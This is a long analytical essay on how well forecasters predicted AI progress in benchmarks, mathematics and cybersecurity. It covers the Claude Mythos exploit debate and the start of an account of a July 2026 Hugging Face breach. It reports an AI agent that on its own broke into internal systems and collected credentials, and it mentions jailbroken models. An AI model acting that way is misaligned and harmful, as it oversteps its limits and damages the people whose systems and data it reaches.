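A question about the cost of the largest AI training runs shows some of the reasoning behind low forecasts. Participants argued that costs had been stable at around $10 million, and that growth in spending could not last. These arguments are hard to reconcile, though each takes the outside view and sounds sensible. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, in the middle of the tournament. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said the training had cost more than $100 million, about ten times the figure that participants had called stable.

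They could not have known that, because OpenAI kept GPT-4 secret until the following March. The second argument is easier to criticize. Exponential growth in spending has to stop eventually, but that is no reason to expect it to stop in any particular year, and the companies could afford to spend far more than $10 million.

Superforecasters should not simply expect more change, because they overestimated progress in clean energy. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the machines captured 10,000. The experts expected even faster progress, with hydrogen at $3.50 and 600,000 tonnes captured. Forecasts of faster progress than the superforecasters expected were more accurate on AI but less accurate on energy. Over all the resolved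 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

Individual participants easily beat a sample of the educated public, but they failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy considerably, probably enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. As the Forecasting Research Institute points out, many questions asked about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do best on such questions. The no-change rule would have done terribly on MATH. The comparison with the trend rule reflects worse on the participants, because it suggests that their own judgment added little accuracy. However, it covers all 38 questions together, so it does not establish that extending the trend would have predicted the AI scores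 correctly.

The next batch of questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and domain experts 9 percent.

### Forecasting one year ahead

Forecasters did much better in the survey of 2025 predictions that Epoch AI analyzed. Their median forecasts for FrontierMath and OSWorld were fairly close to the actual scores, though the median for Cybench was 20 points too low. AI Digest, a newsletter and website, ran the survey and recruited 421 people, largely through its own readers. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

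They also forecast scores on two other benchmarks. RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that 1 marks the level of a human expert's solution. The best score at the start was 0.61, the median forecast was 1.1, and the result was 1.13. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix real software faults, the best score at the start was 71.7 percent, the median forecast was 88 percent, and the result was 80.9 percent. So these enthusiasts sometimes overestimated progress. They also overestimated public alarm, expecting about 2 percent of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6 percent did.

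Some respondents got Cybench, a test of hacking, wrong because they expected AI companies not to publish high scores for fear of scrutiny. Their mistake was about what companies would disclose rather than what models could do. Others said only that the test was hard and did not look at the trend. On related questions, the median respondent gave a 60 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for cybersecurity and a 65 percent chance that it would do so for model autonomy, and OpenAI raised both. It also raised its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, which respondents had thought only 30 percent likely.

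Respondents could also give a range that they were 80 percent sure contained the answer. Depending on the benchmark, 70 to 87 percent of these ranges contained it, and the average across the five benchmarks was 81 percent. This is excellent calibration compared with the overconfident ranges that Kahneman and Tversky described. However, well under half of the respondents gave a usable range, and they may have been the more careful ones.

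These forecasts were much better than those of 2022, probably because the respondents were forecasting only a year ahead and had the latest scores. Belief in imminent superhuman machines apparently does not explain the improvement. Respondents who expected such machines after 2030 predicted benchmark scores slightly more accurately than those who expected them sooner, though the difference was too small to mean anything.

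The FrontierMath result shows how much the latest score can affect a forecast. In December 2024 OpenAI announced the reasoning model o3 and reported that it had raised the best score from 2 percent to about 24 percent. Some people had already answered the survey, and *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that their median forecast for the end of 2025 was out of date by the end of 2024. According to Epoch AI, this early group was about 30 points too low, and the group that answered after o3 was about 10 points too high. The overall median of 40 percent was almost exactly right, but it fell between the forecasts of two groups that were both further off.

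### Todd's scorecard

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had done better but still underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and not by much. Todd suggests that when these leaders promised something within six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have worked well.

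Several of the comparisons come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of forecasters that Todd joined in August 2025. Todd forecast that models would score 23 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public, but models reached 53 percent a year early. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7 percent. They also expected that by the end of 2026 models would succeed four times out of five on tasks that take a skilled person three hours, which models did in April. Todd had forecast six hours by the end of the year, which looked about right in October.

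Todd is not a neutral judge. In March 2025 Todd argued that artificial general intelligence had a significant chance of arriving by 2030, and many readers accused Todd of believing the companies' hype. A finding that everybody underestimated AI supports Todd's earlier position. But Todd also finds fault with Todd's own numbers, and reports that cautious forecasters were right about employment and economic output, where nearly all of them expected little effect by now and there has been little. The boldest forecasts did not come true on time either. Events have moved at 70 to 90 percent of the speed in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress. That still makes it one of the more accurate forecasts on the list.

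Todd gives two reasons for underestimating the pace of progress. The first is that progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster pace would last, so Todd often forecast a pace halfway between the old and the new. This was reasonable when the two reference classes were equally well supported. By the end of 2025 Todd had switched to the faster trend, and the later forecasts were better. The second reason is the arithmetic of how test scores rise, which explains much of the surprise over FrontierMath.

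### Why a steady trend can look like a jump

FrontierMath consists of several hundred original problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. Each has a definite answer, such as a number or a matrix, that a program can check. When the benchmark came out in November 2024, the best models scored under 2 percent, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The top score reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. In August 2025, Todd forecast 32 percent for the end of 2026 and 97 percent for 2030.

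Measured in percentage points, the pace of improvement seems to have doubled. The best score rose by 38 points in the first 13 months, or 2.9 a month, and then by 54 points in nine months, or 6 a month.

Percentage points are a poor unit for this, however. Todd observes that on a logarithmic curve a rise from 2 percent to 4 is as large a step as one from 10 to 20. Near the top this rule breaks down, because a score of 60 percent cannot double. A common remedy is to use log-odds, the natural logarithm of the share of problems a model solves divided by the share it fails:

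log-odds = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

This scale is symmetric, so a rise from 2 to 4 percent counts as much as a rise from 96 to 98 percent. It suits a test on which most problems are moderately difficult. On such a test, a model whose ability improves at a constant rate will solve almost nothing for a long time, then most of the problems in a short time, and then be left with a few very hard ones.

A score of 2 percent is −3.89 in log-odds, 40 percent is −0.41, and 94 percent is 2.75. The score therefore rose by 3.49 in the first 13 months, or 0.27 a month, and by 3.16 in the next nine, or 0.35 a month. On this scale, the pace increased by about 30 percent rather than doubling.

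This result depends on the three scores being comparable. The 40 percent comes from Epoch AI's own testing, but companies also test their own models and often get higher numbers. For example, OpenAI reported about 24 percent for o3, while Epoch's highest figure for it is 18.7 percent, a difference of 0.32 in log-odds. If the 94 percent came from a company's run and was too high by the same amount, the comparable score would be about 92 percent and the recent pace would be 0.32 log-odds a month. The scores must also cover the same problems. FrontierMath has an especially hard fourth tier, on which models still scored below 10 percent in 2025, so a score that includes it is not comparable with one that leaves it out.

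Uncertainty about the lowest score matters more. "Under 2 percent" might mean 1 percent, in which case the early pace would also have been 0.32 a month. The scores are consistent with either a constant pace or a modest acceleration, but they show that the rise from 40 to 94 percent did not require anything unprecedented to happen in 2026.

The trend was steady only on average, though, as two scores from in between make plain:

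| Best score or model | FrontierMath | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | about 2% | −3.89 |
| o3, announced December 2024 | 18.7% | −1.47 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | about 25% | −1.10 |
| End of 2025 | 40% | −0.41 |
| September 2026 | 94% | 2.75 |

More than a third of the total gain came with o3, in about a month, which was a jump on any scale. Progress nearly stopped for the next eight months and then picked up again.

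Extrapolating in August 2025 would have given very different forecasts depending on where the line began and whether it was drawn in log-odds or percentage points. A line in log-odds from the benchmark's release to GPT-5 gives 95 percent for September 2026, almost exactly what happened. Starting that line at o3 instead gives 38 percent. The longer line drawn in percentage points gives 58 percent. Anyone can pick the best line once the answer is known, and a line through two points deserves little confidence even when it turns out right, so the first line's accuracy doesn't show that forecasters should have used it.

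Log-odds also don't predict how fast a score will rise. Some respondents in the 2025 survey expected SWE-bench Verified to climb quickly because it was on the steep part of its curve, but it gained only about 0.5 in log-odds that year, while FrontierMath gained about 3.5 over a slightly longer period. An Epoch AI analyst had thought that 75 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 was not unreasonable, because about three quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level. Models had reached barely more than half of that score by then, but they passed 75 percent within the next nine months.

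A cruder method, the outside view, would have served forecasters rather well, provided they used past benchmarks, not past mathematicians, as the reference class. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that leading benchmarks often saturate (scores get too close to the top to tell models apart) within two years of release. FrontierMath saturated in about 22 months. A forecaster who knew nothing about mathematics but grouped FrontierMath with earlier benchmarks that people had also thought very hard would have come closer than most of those who reasoned from the difficulty of the problems.

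### Problems that nobody had solved

Forecasters had no such curve for open problems in mathematics. Until 2026 AI had solved no famous ones, so extrapolation predicted that it would continue to solve none. Erdil distrusts extrapolation in such cases, and this one produced the worst forecasts of the period.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes a December 2024 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Todd reports that their median forecast for when AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose those seven problems in 2000 and offered a million dollars for each.

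Other forecasters were closer. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. On the forecasting website Metaculus, 17 people answering *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had a median of December 2035, under stricter terms that require the AI to work independently and the solution to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Todd gave it a 7 percent chance by December 2027.

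Working out how likely a forecaster thought an early success was takes more than a median date. Suppose a researcher with a median of 2054 thought the breakthrough equally likely in every year until it came. The chance would then be a little over 2 percent a year, and less than 5 percent by the end of 2026. On the same assumption, the LEAP experts' 60 percent by 2040 comes to about 6 percent a year. People had solved one of the seven Millennium problems in the 26 years to the summer of 2026, or about 4 percent a year, so the typical AI researcher's forecast implied that machines would be slower at this than mathematicians had been.

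The researchers may not have held the date firmly. A year earlier, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) had surveyed 2,778 of their peers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Sarma and colleagues point out that the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. Respondents whose median can move that far in one year are giving rough impressions rather than calculated dates.

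The first result to contradict these forecasts came in May 2026. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*, and more slowly than *n* to any fixed power above 1. An internal OpenAI model disproved this by finding arrangements with many more such pairs. A mathematician wrote in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) that they would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top journal, "without any hesitation", and that no earlier proof by an AI had come close.

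On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the Millennium problems. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the question was whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. The solution shows that the flow can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down, within a finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents worked on it, using a model that OpenAI had not released. The work took about 88 hours, plus another 17 to write and check the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every logical step.

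A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. Mathematicians have a good approximation for how many prime numbers there are up to any number *x* (there are 25 up to 100). The hypothesis is that the approximation's error is at most roughly the size of √*x*, which is a million when *x* is a trillion. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude and published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, guesses that this is more Lean code than people have ever written. Independent mathematicians ran the proof through several proof-checkers the next day and confirmed it.

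AI took less than two years to do what the median researcher had expected to take thirty, and then did it again within eleven weeks. Todd adds that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to have predicted anything of the kind. He did so in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

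### The gap that forecasters expected

Todd attributed the 7 percent partly to not expecting FrontierMath scores to rise so fast, and partly to assuming that there might be a wide gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and having original ideas. Many members of the LEAP panel thought the same. One mathematician on the panel pointed out that Olympiad contestants are school students who have an afternoon and can rely on known techniques, whereas people have spent whole careers on a Millennium problem without making progress.

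Forecasters had good reason to think that a high benchmark score overstated a model's ability to do research. Somebody must already know the answer to a problem before it can go into a benchmark, so there is a way to find it. And because a program checks only the final answer, a model can sometimes reach that answer through an informal argument that would not pass as a proof. Epoch AI had seen models do this on FrontierMath.

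The forecasters wrongly treated a new idea as different in kind from a hard step in a known argument. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* describes a proof's difficulty in terms of the hints a good mathematician would need to find it, with harder proofs needing a longer sequence of hints. After the unit distance result, it was natural to suppose that AI could manage proofs that need few hints but not those that need many. The paper's commentator doubted that this limit would still hold in two years, since it would require AI to be fundamentally less efficient than people at searching through possible hints. On this view, a famous open problem is much harder than a benchmark problem but is not a different kind of task.

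Mathematics also lets a machine search in a way that most fields do not. Lean rejects wrong proofs, so a system can make an enormous number of attempts and discard the bad ones without asking a person. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, they did about 100 years of continuous work, which is longer than a mathematician's career. Because each person has only one career, it was true that Millennium problems consume whole careers, but this was true of people and not of machines.

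Sceptics can still question how much of the new thinking came from machines. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarizes Alpöge's account, in which Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. That satisfies the LEAP panel's wording, which allows for substantial help, but it would not satisfy Metaculus's question, which requires an AI operating independently.

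The Navier-Stokes case is less clear. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, had worked on related problems for almost a year, making heavy use of AI systems from Anthropic and OpenAI, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Simon Willison, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. OpenAI started its own attempt after hearing rumors that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and its team was using an approach similar to Alpöge and Buckmaster's. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had been trained on the drafts the pair had typed into its software. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but by his account he got no answer about training.

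If the drafts did reach the model, its solution is weaker evidence that AI can come up with new ideas unaided. Even the rumor was useful, because knowing that a problem has just been solved is a hint. The forecast of 2054 is still wrong in either case. Buckmaster and Alpöge were also relying on AI, so AI had a large part in solving the problem whichever account is true, and the unit distance result had come four months earlier without any such dispute.

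How harshly to judge the forecasters depends on when they made their forecasts. When the researchers answered in December 2024, the best published FrontierMath score was about 2 percent or had only just risen above that, and no AI had yet reached gold at the Olympiad. They had reason to think a solution was some way off, but not thirty years away. Forecasters in the second half of 2025 knew of the Olympiad gold and a much higher FrontierMath score, and those who still gave very low odds were relying almost entirely on the supposed gap. By May 2026 there was direct evidence against that gap. The commentator on the unit distance proof expected AI to soon solve many problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than they had looked, and the Navier-Stokes result came less than four months later.

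## GPT-2, Claude Mythos Preview and the charge of repeated hype

Outsiders cannot easily test a company's claim that its model is dangerous, especially if the company withholds the model. OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in February 2019, and the harms it feared had not appeared when it released that version nine months later. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, critics suspected another publicity campaign.

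### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given a sentence or two, the model could continue in the same style for a page or more. OpenAI's announcement of 14 February 2019, *Better language models and their implications*, estimated that the model produced reasonable results about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit. It did worse on technical subjects and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

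OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam and abusive posts. It therefore published only a small version with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), while the full version had 1.5 billion. In its announcement, OpenAI called this an experiment, said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledged that other researchers could build something similar. The announcement never described GPT-2 as too dangerous to release, although many headlines did.

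Many AI researchers were scornful. The Next Web collected some of the reactions, including Yann LeCun's joke that perhaps people should stop making babies, since every new human can also spread fake news. Others complained that OpenAI had shown the results to journalists under embargo while researchers could not examine the large model. EFF, a digital-rights group, criticized the company for hinting at dangers without backing them up. But CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, recalled that people working on AI policy had mostly welcomed the decision, even if they thought this model was not especially risky.

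OpenAI then released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. Between releases, the company and its partners looked for signs of misuse. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, reported that people on public forums had discussed misusing GPT-2 but showed little technical skill, and that these discussions had declined by mid-May. The partners' experiments were less reassuring. In one, 72 percent of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real *New York Times* articles, though a person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples. In another, researchers adapted GPT-2 to write extremist propaganda. Still, in November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

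This finding is weaker than it sounds because few people had a model as large as the full GPT-2 before November, so the months without signs of harm mostly tested the smaller versions. Solaiman and colleagues also warned that they could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing. But the delay had achieved little by November. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a similar model with 8.3 billion parameters. GPT-2 was thus a mild false alarm. OpenAI warned of a possible harm, said it was unsure, and saw no sign of the harm over the following months.

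### What Anthropic announced

In 2026, Anthropic was concerned about computer security. A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an *exploit* is the code or input that uses it. Finding a vulnerability and building an exploit for it take different skills, and most attacks require both. The usual defense is a patch, a change to the software that removes the flaw.

On 7 April, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model had found serious vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a system known mainly for its security. Anthropic engineers without security training had asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning. Anthropic therefore launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50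 organizations, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, access to the model so that they could find and patch flaws before attackers had a comparable one. It offered the partners up to $100 million in free use.

In an experiment on the Firefox browser, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous leading model, turned known flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. On CyberGym, a benchmark of known vulnerabilities in real software, Mythos Preview scored 83.1 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6 percent.

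Outsiders could check very little of this. Carlini and colleagues wrote that more than 99 percent of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched, so publishing the details would help attackers. Instead they published cryptographic fingerprints of some unreleased reports. Once Anthropic releases a report, anyone can use its fingerprint to confirm that the report existed in April, but until then outsiders can't learn anything about its contents from the fingerprint.

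### The case against the announcement

The next day Marcus, in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, objected that the Firefox test had been too easy. As a footnote in the announcement confirms, Anthropic ran it without the browser's sandbox, which keeps a hostile web page away from the rest of the computer. The 181 exploits therefore can't be counted as ways to take over somebody's computer. But Opus 4.6 took the same test and almost always failed, so the missing sandbox cannot explain the difference between the models.

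Cal Newport made a more detailed case in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*. He pointed out that Anthropic had already used Opus 4.6 to find more than 500 exploitable vulnerabilities, some of them decades old. The claims for Mythos Preview were almost the same, with "thousands" in place of 500. He concluded that the new model might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned to do better on a few benchmarks.

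Newport was right that finding vulnerabilities was not a new ability. But Anthropic was more worried about exploits, as Cheng, Lucas and colleagues explained in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (May 2026). The April announcement had already contrasted Opus 4.6's skill at finding flaws with its near-total failure to exploit them, so this was not an excuse invented later. Newport cited a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 exploited 87 percent of the known vulnerabilities it was given. Yet Opus 4.6, a far stronger model, nearly always failed Anthropic's test. That test must have been much harder, so the GPT-4 result is little evidence about whether Mythos Preview could do something new.

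Newport also described the 16.5-point gain on CyberGym as solid incremental progress. That is a fair reading, and a later correction supports it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts Opus 4.6 at 74 percent, which cuts the gain to about 9 points. However, CyberGym mostly tests whether a model can make a program crash when given a description of the flaw, which is much easier than taking control of a computer. Epoch AI also judged that the best models had nearly reached the highest score the benchmark allows. Even a much better model could not have scored much higher, so CyberGym was a poor guide for both Anthropic's supporters and its critics.

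Another argument relied on an experiment by the security company AISLE, which reported that small, cheap models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In one test, all eight models found the same vulnerability. Newport cited this experiment and a similar result from the head of the AI company Hugging Face, but a reader commented under the article that both were the same experiment. The reader also quoted AISLE's caveat that it had shown the models the faulty code directly, often with hints. Mythos Preview had started with whole programs, most of whose code was sound. AISLE argued that a well-designed search system narrows the task in much the same way, which is plausible, but its experiment did not test that step.

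The best objection came from Heidy Khlaaf, who once worked on safety at OpenAI and is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute. She pointed out that Anthropic had given no rate of false positives, meaning reports of vulnerabilities that turn out not to exist, and no comparison with existing security tools, and that withholding the model prevented independent experts from measuring either. The security researcher Bruce Schneier and his co-author David Lie agreed in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*. Anthropic had reported that its contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of 198 cases, but Schneier and Lie noted that this does not show how often the model raised a false alarm. They called the published examples a "highlight reel", though they also took the decision to withhold the model as evidence that Anthropic was serious.

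### What outsiders could see in April

The available independent evidence supported a middle position. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview that month and, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*, found it better at attacks than any previously available model, but unable to attack well-defended networks reliably on its own.

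Maintainers of widely used free software had noticed a change before the announcement. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), said in late March that the kernel's security team used to get "AI slop", reports that were obviously wrong. "Something happened a month ago, and the world switched," he said, in an interview that Willison (2026) quoted. The new reports described real flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer project curl, was spending hours a day on reports that people had written with AI.

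Mythos Preview cannot have caused most of this, since hardly anybody outside Anthropic had it yet. Kroah-Hartman did not know the cause, but he thought that either many tools had improved or many people had started looking, according to AI Beat's *Something happened a month ago, and the world switched* (2026). These maintainers had no model to sell, so their reports made it hard to dismiss AI bug-finding as marketing. The reports also supported Newport's view that Mythos Preview was not unique.

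Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, weighed this evidence well at the time. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* quotes him as saying that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but that he expected the caution to be warranted in this case.

### The rise in reported vulnerabilities

Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (July 2026) did not depend on Anthropic's own figures. It counted vulnerabilities in a public register that were rated high or critical and reported by 21 well-known organizations. In June these organizations published about 1,500, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the April announcement.

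The counts change as people revise old entries in the register. Epoch AI (2026) later raised the old record from about 440 to about 490 and the June count to about 1,550, which slightly lowered the ratio between them to a little over three. But July's total was about 2,500, or about five times the record.

Such a count depends on how hard people search as well as on how good their tools are. If organizations had spent three times as much on searching, with the same results per dollar, they could have produced the June figure without a better model. They were certainly spending more. Anthropic had given its partners free use, OpenAI had started a similar program called Daybreak, and the publicity had made many other companies look. Eight of the 21 organizations, if Linux counts as one, were among the partners Anthropic named at launch, so the count draws heavily on the places where the search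 was most intense.

Other models contributed too. By September, researchers had used GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, to help find more than 1,000 critical vulnerabilities in major free-software projects, according to TechSpot (2026). After several years at about 500, the number of vulnerabilities fixed in each Linux release was approaching 2,000. This rise is good evidence that AI had changed the search for software flaws, but weak evidence that Mythos Preview in particular was responsible.

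Severity ratings are another possible cause of the rise. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026) of the security firm VulnCheck reports that Claude rated 91.5 percent of the findings as high or critical, while the maintainers of the affected software rated only 51.3 percent that way. If organizations had copied ratings from an AI model, Epoch AI's count would be too high. But this probably explains little of the rise, because most of the 21 organizations publish flaws in their own products and have no reason to make those flaws look worse.

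Finally, part of the rise may be temporary. Many of the flaws were years old, and each can be found and fixed only once. A large search of old code would therefore make reports surge and then decline, even if the tools stayed equally good. The count was still rising in July, so that explanation had not yet been tested.

The best way to tell whether a model finds more vulnerabilities because it is better or because people searched harder would be to give two models the same code and the same budget. Epoch AI found no benchmark that still did this well for vulnerability discovery. Results from two real projects point in opposite directions. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities that it found in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6, but the two searches may not have been equally thorough. In curl, which people had already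 scanned with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and reported four others that turned out not to be vulnerabilities. Stenberg saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools. The curl result suggests that earlier models could find much of what Mythos Preview found, at least when people had used them to scan the code.

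Anthropic published the missing false-positive rate in May. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the model's high- and critical-rated findings in free software. They judged 90.6 percent to be real and 62.4 percent to be as serious as claimed. These figures partly address Khlaaf's criticism and do not suggest that most of the model's findings were false alarms.

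Garrity's figures from September are less favorable to Anthropic. The company's public ledger listed 202 findings as fixed and 245 as withdrawn, so more than half of the findings with an outcome had been withdrawn. But another 2,096 were still waiting for a fix, and the final share of good reports could be much higher, because a maintainer can often reject a bad report faster than repair a real flaw. Garrity still had good reason to question Anthropic's accuracy claims, particularly since its ledger and dashboard gave different totals for fixes.

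### Motive, capability, release and harm

In June, after Anthropic had released a public version of the model, Marcus's *The revenge of Claude Mythos* made the comparison with GPT-2 explicit. It described a routine of "scare, hype, release" and noted that three people behind the 2019 GPT-2 announcement, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, were now at Anthropic. Neither Marcus's April article nor Newport's had mentioned GPT-2. Their early doubts rested on the Firefox test, the benchmark scores and AISLE's experiment, so whatever they got wrong did not come from the comparison with GPT-2.

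Those three make up nearly half of the seven authors listed on the original GPT-2 announcement. But people who sincerely worried about misuse in 2019 would also be likely to withhold a model in 2026. Clark told MIT Technology Review in 2019 that OpenAI wanted to create examples of how to handle high-stakes research, because there were none. The overlap is consistent with both hype and sincere concern, so it provides little evidence for either. Anthropic also had a financial motive to impress customers and investors, and Marcus points out that its valuation jumped afterwards. That motive is a good reason to ask for proof, but it does not make the claim false.

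The comparison between GPT-2 and Mythos Preview is weakest on capability. GPT-2 could write passable text, but a propagandist still had to choose the good samples and get people to read them. A working exploit is much closer to being an attack. The evidence that Mythos Preview was better at making exploits also strengthened after April. Epoch AI combined about 15 security benchmarks and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent range of three to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because they had seen scores from an early version of Mythos Preview. The later version completed the entire attack on one of the AI Security Institute's simulated networks in three of ten attempts, and no other model completed it.

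This result rules out Newport's suggestion that the model was merely tuned for a few tests. It also puts Anthropic's claim in perspective, since at the earlier pace a model this good at exploits would have arrived around November 2026 anyway. It remains unclear whether the model is also much better at finding vulnerabilities. Schneier went further in June, flatly denying in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Mythos Preview was better at this than other models. Epoch AI's more cautious conclusion fits the mixed results from Firefox and curl better.

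The later release partly fits Marcus's pattern. On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. It released two successors 18 days later, on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5 went to selected partners, and Claude Fable 5, the same model with safeguards, went to the public. Readers could reasonably wonder how Anthropic had solved the problem so quickly.

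But Anthropic had said in April that it eventually wanted to release models of this class with safeguards, so the release was not a reversal. *Behold Mythos!* explains that Fable 5 either refuses requests about cybersecurity or passes them to a less capable model, so the public still did not get what Anthropic had withheld. OpenAI, by contrast, eventually published all of GPT-2, including the files needed to run it without restrictions. This difference depends on the safeguards working, and the evidence that they do came largely from Anthropic, which described them as extremely difficult but not impossible to break.

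Marcus observed in June that the world had not ended. That is true, but two months without a disaster would be expected whether the danger was exaggerated or the restrictions worked. After November 2019 anyone could try to misuse the full GPT-2, whereas in 2026 most attackers never had the unrestricted Mythos Preview. The absence of disaster is therefore weaker evidence of exaggeration for Mythos Preview than it eventually was for GPT-2. In July, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a security test by using previously unknown flaws, so the ability to exploit such flaws was not confined to Anthropic's models or to demonstrations.

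Even a rise in attacks would be hard to attribute to one model. Kroah-Hartman's *LLMs and the kernel security process* gives the average time before attackers exploit a vulnerability as 63 days in 2018, 32 days in 2020, five days in 2024 and minus seven days in 2026. The negative figure presumably means that attackers typically used flaws a week before the public learned of them. Most of the decline happened before Mythos Preview existed.

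## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it was worried about what attackers would do with such a model. Three months later, AI models carried out a serious break-in without an attacker directing them, but the first people to publish accounts of it assumed there was one.

### The first account

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), posted on 16 July, reported that an intruder had spent a weekend moving through part of the company's internal systems, reading some datasets and collecting credentials. An AI agent had carried out the entire intrusion. Such an agent is a model that pursues a task in many steps by running commands and reading the results. Hugging Face wrote that the incident matched "the 'agentic attacker' scenario the industry has been forecasting".

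The company did not know which model the agent used. It said the model might have been a jailbroken hosted model, meaning a commercial one whose safety rules somebody had bypassed, or an unrestricted open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

Within days, Hugging Face correctly recognized the most surprising fact about the intrusion, that an agent had run it from start to finish. Its staff could match the agent's pace only by using AI themselves. The forecast probably helped by giving them a category for the event. But in that category, an agentic attacker meant a criminal or spy using an agent as a tool, and both of the company's guesses were about how such a person might have got one. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* likewise warned that criminals and state hackers were starting to develop such tools. Hugging Face also described separating real damage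 from "decoy activity", as if somebody had been trying to mislead investigators. It later found that most of the agent's actions had failed, so some of the apparent decoys may have been failed actions.

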